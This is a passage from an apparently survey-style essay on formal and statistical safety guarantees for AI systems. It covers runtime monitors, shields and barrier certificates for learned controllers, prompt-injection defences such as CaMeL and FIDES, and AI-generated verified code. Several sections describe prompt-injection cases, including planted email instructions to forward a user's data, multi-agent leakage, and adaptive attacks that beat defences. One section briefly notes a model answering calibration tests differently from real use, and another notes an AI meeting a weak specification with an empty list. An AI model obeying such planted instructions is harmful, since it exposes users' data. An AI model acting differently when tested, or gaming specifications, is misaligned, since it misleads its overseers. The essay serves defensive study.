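An attacker chooses inputs that the model handles badly, so the calibration sample no longer represents those inputs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, replaced some true claims in language-model answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully true answers dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the share but left many more answers empty. A real defender also would not know how many false claims to add.

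Exchangeability fails in the same way if a model recognises calibration questions as a test and answers them differently from real ones. Calibrating on a random sample of real use would reduce this problem.

Randomised smoothing covers deliberate attacks, but only within the certified radius. An attacker can still change the image by more than this radius, or push the vote close enough to a tie that the system refuses to answer. For text, the radius is hard to interpret because replacing a single word can be a large numerical change.

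### Long agent tasks

The steps of an agent's task depend on one another, since an early mistake changes what the agent sees later. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this dependence as an open problem, because applying conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole task.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the steps. For a 5% limit over 50 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.1%. The 5% limit then holds regardless of how the failures depend on one another, but *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that this method is too cautious when errors tend to occur together. A 0.1% limit also requires at least 999 calibration cases for each step, and those cases must resemble the situations the agent's earlier actions create.

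A better approach is to treat a whole task as one case. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) take the scores that a program gives an agent's progress after every step and convert them into a running measure of evidence that the task will fail. They record the highest value this measure reaches in each successful calibration run, and use those values to set the threshold at which an alarm stops a run. This limits the probability that the alarm ever stops a successful run, however many steps the run takes. On one dataset, stopping runs that seemed likely to fail preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

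This guarantee limits false alarms, but safety depends more on missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that the same method can limit missed failures instead. It would then have to be calibrated on a sample of failed runs, and there may be none for the rarest and most serious failures. Both versions require new tasks to be exchangeable with those used for calibration, which is doubtful after an update to the agent or the websites it uses.

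### Where these methods are in use

Outside AI safety, *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction on election night in 2020 to put ranges around its estimates of uncounted votes. The language-model experiments above included some models large enough to be useful, but they used benchmark questions with known answers and did not check whether these were exchangeable with real users' requests. These guarantees are therefore at the second maturity level, shown on small examples. Randomised smoothing is at the same level. It works on full-size image classifiers, but real attackers can make changes larger than the small radius it covers.

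Statistical guarantees are most promising for narrow, repetitive work, because staff can keep labelling a random sample of real cases. Kotte's models had an average error of about 3% when extracting information into a fixed format, so they could meet a 10% limit without withholding anything.

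## Keeping a learned controller inside proved limits

Statistical guarantees hold only while new cases resemble old ones, and nobody can promise that for a car in traffic. Engineers who build robots, vehicles and aircraft can instead let a neural network control the machine and have a small, verified program that can overrule it. The safety proof then covers the small program and the physics of the machine, so the network can be arbitrarily large and opaque. This applies the gatekeeper idea to machines simple enough for engineers to model well.

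### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. The main controller performs well but has no guarantee. The backup controller is simple enough to verify and may do little more than keep the machine safe. A monitor switches control between the two.

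Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and the backup controller can only brake in a straight line. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the brakes take half a second to grip after the monitor intervenes, the car covers another 10 m. The monitor must therefore intervene by the time the lorry is 50 m away.

The monitor has to check that the backup could still stop the car if the network stayed in charge until the next check, not just that the car is safe now. As long as the monitor hands over control before that stops being true, the car never hits the lorry, however badly the network drives. The monitor also has to assume that the network will do the most dangerous thing it can. If the network could accelerate the car at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, the car would need about 54 m to stop.

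The trusted base includes the monitor, the backup, the switch between controllers, the distance sensor, the brakes and the grip of the road, but not the network.

### Shielding a system while it learns

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a verified program, called a shield, to the training process. The shield can remove unsafe actions from the system's options before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

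A program builds a shield by treating the environment as an opponent. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. Suppose a water tank overflows above 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and a valve that opens must stay open for three seconds. The shield must forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres, even if the overflow would come only in the third second.

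This calculation requires a simplified model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds one automatically for small grid worlds, such as a slippery cliff beside a pool of lava. The software writes the model for PRISM, the probability-checking program from the Oxford project, and computes the shield once, before training. The user chooses how much risk to allow. Results on grid worlds like these are at the second maturity level, shown on small examples.

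### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is abrupt, since the network is fully in charge at one moment and the backup brakes hard the next. Control barrier functions allow a safety program to intervene gradually. A control barrier function *h* measures the safety margin in each state. It is zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. At every step, the program allows only commands for which

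*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(state),

where γ is a fixed number greater than 0 and at most 1. If *h* is at least zero now, the right-hand side is too, so *h* never becomes negative and the machine never leaves the safe region.

For the car, the margin *h* can be the distance to the lorry minus the distance needed to stop. At 20 m/s and 100 m from the lorry, *h* is 50 m. With γ = 0.1 and ten checks per second, the car may use up at most a tenth of its margin between checks. At constant speed it uses up 2 m between checks, so the program lets it hold its speed until the margin falls to 20 m, 70 m from the lorry. The program then slows the car gradually. With γ = 1, it would wait until the margin had almost run out. A smaller γ gives a smoother ride but an earlier intervention.

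If the network outputs a forbidden command, the program usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest allowed one. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes uses in automotive safety systems and in robots that walk across stepping stones.

The condition helps only if the machine can always satisfy it. If *h* were the distance to the lorry, a car 5 m away at 20 m/s would count as safe, although no brakes could stop it in time. For a machine with many variables, calculating an exact function that accounts for such limits takes too long. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues avoid this calculation in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from an aircraft's current state. It uses the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, which must end in a state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely.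 Guardrails mixes the pilot's commands with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

In September 2024, the team tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it never crossed the virtual boundary around the forbidden airspace.

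The aircraft's acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because its response to commands was more complicated than in the model. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down. The guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. That seems fair for altitude and airspace, where the override has reached the third maturity level (shown on a realistic system). The theorem holds no matter who gives the commands, so a pilot trying to break the limits is a good test of it. But the flights don't show how much performance a learned controller would lose under such supervision.

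### Certificates that a network proposes

Engineers can sometimes prove, without relying on an override, that a learned controller is safe if they can find a certificate for it. One kind, a Lyapunov function, is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. It proves that the system settles at its target. Because the function never rises, a system that starts inside a region bounded by a fixed value of the function also stays there. A barrier certificate proves only safety. It has low values where the system starts and high values in unsafe states, and the system can never cross from low to high.

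People used to derive such functions by hand or with algebraic software, which becomes very difficult for complicated systems. A neural network can supply one instead. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first train the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. They then use a verifier to check every state, because a function that meets the conditions at a million points can still violate them somewhere in between. If the verifier finds a violation, the researchers add it to the training data and repeat the process.

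The verifier can be a tool for checking neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to give it the controller, the physics and the proposed function as a single calculation. The tool then tries to prove that the function's value decreases over time from every state where that value is within a given range.

The same division of labour works for computer chips. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe (2024) reports that neural networks generated certificates for standard hardware designs and a solver checked them. The method outperformed the best academic and commercial tools.

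### Bounding the chance of ever failing

Random disturbances such as gusts of wind can raise the value of any such function in a given step, so researchers require only that it does not rise on average from one step to the next. A function with this property is called a supermartingale. If a supermartingale *V* is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the system starts, and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1%.

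To see why, imagine freezing the system as soon as it enters an unsafe state. The average of *V* at any later time is still at most 1. If *p* is the probability that the system has entered an unsafe state by then, those cases contribute at least 1,000*p* to the average, and the other cases cannot reduce it because *V* is never negative. So 1,000*p* ≤ 1, and *p* is at most 0.001. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000.

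This bound does not get worse with time, but it relies on an accurate description of the disturbances. If the real disturbances were slightly stronger and *V* rose by up to 0.0001 per step on average, the bound would double to 0.2% after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes for a controller that acts ten times a second.

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) also require *V* to fall by a minimum amount on average until the system reaches its target. The certificate then covers reaching the target as well as avoiding danger. They tested the method on three tasks.

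Their follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), shows how weak the proved guarantees can be. In one task, a point moves through a square of nine rooms while random noise disturbs it, and it must reach the opposite corner without touching a wall. The system has only two variables, but the method could not verify one network for the whole journey. The researchers then split the journey into stages and trained a network for each. The verified route has three stages with guaranteed success rates of about 72%, 62% and 75%, which multiply to 33%. That guarantee is too low to approve a robot, though the true success rate is probably much higher, since none of the plotted journeys hit a wall.

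### Certificates for large systems

Splitting every variable's range creates a number of boxes that grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does with the pixels of an image. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for monotone systems, in which raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. In the paper's motorway model, for example, more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. If the only danger is that values get too high, checking a few well-chosen corners of each box is enough, because no state in the box leads to higher values than the top corner does.

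Certifying a motorway model with 1,000 variables took about nine minutes. Certifying a network of 13,659 oscillators, laid out like a power grid, took about 13 minutes and needed only 13,666 queries to a simulator. On another test problem, two earlier methods handled two variables but did not finish within 12 hours with three.

These figures are impressive, but they come from simulated systems that are already monotone. A drone, by contrast, can fly too low as well as too high, and steering away from one obstacle can bring it closer to another. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their benchmarks don't test this. The certificate also assumes that the simulator is accurate.

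Another way to certify a large system is to certify its parts separately and prove that the guarantees still hold when the parts are connected. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies lines of vehicles in which one driver's small change of speed could grow into a traffic jam further back. Each car has its own Lyapunov function, which measures how far the car is from its intended state. Suppose the function's next value for each car is at most 0.6 times its current value plus 0.3 times the current value for the car ahead. These factors add up to 0.9, so without new disturbances the largest value in the line shrinks by at least 10% per step, however many cars there are. A verifier can check this condition one car at a time, and cars with the same design can use the same certificate.

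Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, extend the approach to robots whose neighbours change as they move. Their certificates cover both avoiding collisions and reaching a goal. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) proves that the parts' barrier functions add up to a certificate for the whole system if the connections between the parts meet a further condition. Zhou and his coauthors tested both of their methods only in simulation, so compositional certificates for learned controllers remain at the second maturity level.

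### Wrong sensors and wrong physics

The monitor in the braking example relies on a sensor to locate the lorry. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 5 m, the monitor can intervene at 55 m, but no margin helps if the sensor misses the lorry completely. Several copies of a vision network wouldn't help either, because they would all make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. It relies on different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail together.

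A shield can also account for uncertainty about where the machine is. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The network then returns a set of possible positions, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them. The test was a simulation with 15 possible states. The guarantee could fail if fog or a different airport made the calibration images unrepresentative.

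Errors in the physical model can be just as serious. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop. A monitor that still intervenes at 50 m would let it hit the lorry at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The monitor could always use the wet-road braking rate, but then it would brake much too early on dry days.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues instead add a margin for the largest error of a learned model. They measure the error on a grid of states and calculate how much worse it could be between the grid points. This requires a limit on how sharply the real system can respond, which they assume engineers know from physics. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, update the model during operation. They flew a real drone through a canyon with unknown disturbances and used flight measurements to refine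 the range of disturbances their safety check had to cover. This made the check less restrictive, and they report no loss of safety.

A complete proof is still not possible for many open environments. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. The monitor must therefore check those assumptions too, such as those about how well the road grips.

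### No safe fallback, or too much caution

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and even a car, which usually can stop, may have no safe option if another vehicle is close behind it. Each hazard can have its own barrier function, but *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that a single command has to satisfy all the active limits at once. The paper assumes that such a command exists.

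A system can check a new escape plan at each step instead of relying on one backup that works everywhere. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that keep the last plan they found to be safe and can return to it at any time. If the main controller's next command would lead to a state with no safe plan, the machine follows the stored plan instead. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions with each other even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method still needs a safe plan to start with, and the computer has to finish each check in time.

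A backup controller can be too cautious. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional Simplex design stays in control forever once it has taken over. Their version returns control to the network when this is safe, and retrains the network so that it needs fewer interventions. They applied it to a rover in a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof doesn't rely on the network.

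### What it would take to certify one

Aircraft already carry systems that watch for dangerous situations, though these supervise human pilots rather than neural networks. Commercial aircraft use one that warns of mid-air collisions and recommends a manoeuvre. Automatic ground collision avoidance takes control of a military jet when it predicts that the jet will hit the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up, which can save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

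Complex learned controllers do not fit current certification standards because nobody can verify them in the way those standards require. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a proposal to verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic instead. This would suit the FAA's existing practice of planning for the failure of any single component. In early trials, people can add another layer of protection. A flight-test plan in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) has a neural network fly in formation with a crewed aircraft while a safety pilot on board stands ready to take over.

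The network's reliability matters even with a verified backup. If the network needs rescuing once an hour, the monitor and backup can fail at most once in a billion rescues to meet the FAA's target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. If it needs rescuing once in 10,000 hours, they can fail once in 100,000 rescues.

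## Language-model agents with security limits built into their structure

Engineers can limit which actions an assistant takes when it reads email and uses a company's software, and what can influence those actions, even though a monitor can't rely on distances and speeds as it can in a car. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of someone emailing an assistant and telling it to forward all of its owner's messages to a third party. Such instructions could also be in a web page, a support ticket or a shared document.

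### Why training gives no guarantee

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into a web form, and the website's program pasted them into a database query. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the query before adding the user's input, so the database could not treat the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this solution doesn't work inside a language model. A database query has a grammar that separates commands from data, but a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of ordinary language. Developers have also trained it to follow instructions wherever they appear.

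Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in emails, or tell it to do so in its prompt. This makes a harmful action less likely, but nothing stops the action if the model still proposes it, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out about prompts. An attacker can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, used as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

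Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate its security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that change the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

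### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to stay secure even if an email manipulates the model that reads it. It uses two language models, an idea Willison proposed earlier. The planning model plans the actions and never receives untrusted text, which goes only to a reading model that has no tools. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, carries out the plan.

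Suppose a user writes, "Summarise Bob's latest email and send the summary to Julie." The email contains an instruction to send the user's contracts to an outside address. The example is invented, but the steps follow the descriptions of CaMeL by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and by TechSpot:

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short Python program that fetches Bob's latest email, asks the reading model for a summary, and sends the result to Julie.
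2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it in a variable. It labels the variable with where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The reading model summarises the email. The planted instruction may fool this model, but without tools it can only produce text.
4. The interpreter stores that text as the summary and gives it the email's labels.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing messages. If the labels show that Julie may read it, the interpreter sends it. Otherwise it blocks the message or asks the user.

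The contracts are safe because no line of the program fetches them, and the planning model finished writing the program before any model read the email. In this case, the attacker can at most make the summary false.

The policy matters more when untrusted data supplies an important detail. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address in Bob's email, the attacker could have chosen the recipient without changing the plan. Only a policy on who may receive the summary would prevent that.

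### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's design provides control-flow integrity. As Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, this means the agent can make only the tool calls laid out in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. If the program adds a meeting to the calendar whenever an email asks for one, an attacker's email can create a false calendar entry but cannot trigger a payment. This holds for any email an attacker could write. Policies also guarantee that every tool call satisfies the rules for its labels.

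The trusted base includes the interpreter, the tools and their descriptions, the labels and the policies, but not the reading model. It also includes the user's request, which is a problem if an attacker tricks the user into pasting in malicious text. The planning model must also interpret the request correctly, since the design does not prevent planning mistakes that occur without an attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report other researchers' finding that the interpreter can label a variable as trusted even though its value depends on an untrusted condition. For example, a program might set a variable to "yes" unless an email mentions a merger. The variable then reveals whether the email mentions one, although the program copied none of its text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's exceptions and flexible data types make such indirect flows of information hard to analyse,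 and recommends a simpler language built for security.

### Choosing one action at a time

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one action at a time. Information-flow control means labelling data and using the labels to decide where the data may go and what it may influence. In FIDES, an integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

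FIDES can enforce two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data could have influenced the planner's choice. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read all the information in it.

If the planner read an untrusted email, it could not make any more payments during that task. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with the name of a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

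Sometimes the planner has to learn something from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES gives the emails to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no. A malicious email can change that answer, but a single word can't contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the details in a fixed format, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. The yes or no still comes from untrusted data, so the policy has to make an exception for it.

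The formal guarantee for confidential data is explicit secrecy, which means that the data cannot flow directly to anyone not permitted to read it. An observer might still learn something about the data from which tools the agent uses. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would be too restrictive, because the agent could do almost nothing publicly visible after reading anything confidential.

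### Rules for existing agents

CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to build the agent in a particular way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the more general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper considers meaningful guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents based on current language models, and recommends building agents for narrower jobs.

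Developers can instead give an existing agent a runtime policy, which is a set of rules that a program checks before allowing each tool call. The simplest rules forbid a tool completely. Others depend on what the agent has already done, such as a rule against emailing outsiders after opening a customer's file. Only a check during the task can enforce these.

Policy languages differ in what their rules can express. Progent's rules cover the tool and the details of each call, but do not track where those details came from. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences of calls and can compare values between steps, for example to check that a payment goes to the account named on an earlier invoice. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can trace data back through several steps and agents.

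Sapien also lets a rule query a language model. The model's answer may be wrong, so such a rule gives no firm guarantee. The same is true of a learned predictor used as a guardrail, as in Scientist AI.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks that block forbidden actions could increase the number of tasks an agent completed, because some of those actions would have made the task impossible to finish.

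### What the protection costs

Most of these systems' results come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat software. Researchers plant an attacker's instructions in the data and record whether the agent carries them out. Only six of the tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such changes.

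| Protection and benchmark | Model | Tasks solved, without → with protection | Successful attacks, without → with | Added cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | o3 | 84% → 77% | none with protection | about 2.8 times the tokens | Narisetty and colleagues, from the CaMeL paper |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 | not given | Costa and colleagues |
| Progent, part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 45% → 27% | 26% → 4% | about 15 times the model calls | Narisetty and colleagues |
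| CaMeL, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53% → 0% | 38% → 0% | not given | Li and colleagues |
| Progent, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53% → 7% | 38% → 2% | not given | Li and colleagues |

FIDES solved far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, partly because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to forbid. An ordinary agent under the same policies solved only 42% of tasks, so FIDES recovered some of the loss by hiding untrusted text in variables. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, its advantage over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

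CaMeL solved no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. During these tasks, the agent comes across useful instructions that a fixed plan may have no step for, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Li and colleagues built every task this way and told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so this result does not predict how CaMeL would do at ordinary office work, but it shows that CaMeL's good AgentDojo score depended on tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

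Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, solved 55% of the AgentDyn tasks, while 9% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that such training may be the more practical defence. That seems reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, but if 9% of standard attacks succeed, the risk is far too high for an agent that can move money.

Protection reduces agents' performance less as models improve. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported results for five models on a benchmark in which several agents work together on industrial maintenance tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

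Newer models also resist the standard attacks better, even without protection. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not make GPT-5.5 immune, because adaptive attacks in a large public competition exposed weaknesses in every frontier model tested. The main argument for structural protection is therefore that it covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

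Evidence from adaptive attacks on the structural defences is still limited. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops agent-security tools, wrote an attack aimed at the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. But they tested only one small model, and the disguise they used may have made the attack less persuasive to the agent.

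### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

Fixed plans are hardest to use with an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who include some of CaMeL's designers, had the planning model write branches for everything it expected might happen, such as a pop-up or a failed click. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo.

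On 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without protection, the protected agent solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five. Reaching 62 requires someone to recognise which attempt worked. The token cost was 1.88 times that of the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES cost 29.6 times as much, because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

In response to critics of fixed plans, Foerster and colleagues argue that computer tasks are more predictable than they look. They found that results depended mostly on the planning model, so they expect better models to close more of the gap. This is plausible for common interruptions such as pop-ups, but no model can plan for a necessary step that it has no basis for predicting.

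A misleading screen can also make the agent take the wrong branch of a valid plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, checking the screen against the page's code and consulting a second model, but their attacks got past both.

### When agents call other agents

A team of agents can be vulnerable even when each agent is protected separately. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents were all running CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator stored the text safely in a variable, but then put it in a message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider.

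Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by splitting each message between agents into a trusted instruction and separate data that the receiving planner cannot see. The interpreter blocks any tool's output from entering the instruction. Across the five models they tested, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the new method. On the maintenance tasks, the new method lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Their argument for its security covers only teams in which each agent takes requests from a single superior.

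### Labels, approvals and false information

Somebody has to write the policies and assign the first labels. According to Narisetty and colleagues, none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to label data in a real company, and the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds that these defences need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without extra policies because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore measure only control-flow integrity.

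When a policy blocks a useful action, the agent can ask the user for permission. But users may tire of frequent requests and approve a harmful one, and an attacker can try to make the request look safe. Foerster and colleagues note that a CaMeL user could instead inspect the whole plan before it runs. That would replace many interruptions with one, though few users would read a plan that is 213 lines of code.

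Data can also be false even when its labels are correct. If Bob's email contains false sales figures, CaMeL can deliver them to Julie without breaking any rule. CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that only change the text a person reads.

False data can also lead to harmful actions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make untrusted text look like a trusted detail, such as the name of a comment's author. The agent still performs the user's task, but with the attacker's data. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that stopped almost all ordinary injections. Choi and colleagues recommend separating trusted from untrusted data within each tool's output. FIDES can already label each field of an email separately, but developers have to decide which fields to trust.

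### Use in products

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft writes in its announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), that most agents in production still rely on a warning in the prompt or a homemade list of permitted actions. Researchers have tested structural protection with full-size commercial models, but mostly on simulated tasks with labels they assigned themselves. This puts the guarantees at the second maturity level, shown on small examples. Companies that adopt FIDES could provide the missing evidence about whether real labels and policies are accurate enough.

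## AI-written software with machine-checked proofs

The interpreter that carries out CaMeL's plans and the monitor that overrules a car's neural network are ordinary programs, and a bug in either could defeat the protection it provides. Engineers know how to prove such programs correct, but the work used to take experts years, and AI can now do much of it. An untrusted AI system writes a program and a proof that it meets its specification, and if a small trusted checker rejects the proof, the AI tries again. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model in this role as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates".

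### One function and its specification

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the request might look like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

The first line names the input *a* and the result *r*. The second is the specification, a postcondition that the result must satisfy for every input. It requires that no number in *r* is larger than a later one.

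An AI could meet this specification with a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so Dafny would accept the program. The programmer forgot to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input, which takes one more line:

```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which numbers a list contains and how often each one occurs. Only the correctly sorted list meets both conditions.

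A correct program also needs a proof. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and puts it in the right place among those already sorted. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. The invariant is that after *k* rounds the first *k* numbers are in order and the list still contains the same numbers as at the start. This is true when *k* is zero, and each round preserves it. When *k* reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies both postconditions. The programmer or the AI writes the invariant, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the remaining steps.

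Verus does the same for Rust, a language for low-level software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Verus specifications do not appear in the finished program, so they do not slow it down. In Lean, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes, the programmer states the specification as a theorem about the function and builds the proof interactively. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), other programs can check the same proofs independently. Dafny and Verus usually need less detailed proofs, but their users have to trust a solver much larger than Lean's kernel. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are older proof assistants that resemble Lean.

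### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). Its developers, the Trustworthy Systems group, finished the first proof in 2009 using Isabelle. They report about 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C code. The whole project took about 25 person-years. The proof did not cover the start-up code or the code written directly in the processor's instructions.

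The CompCert compiler translates C programs into processor instructions, and its proof shows that those instructions do what the original program required. The compiler and its proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, suggest two reasons why this was so much less work than the seL4 kernel. First, a compiler only has to preserve the meaning of a program, whereas a kernel's correct behaviour has no short description. Second, a compiler works in separate stages, so its proof divides into separate parts.

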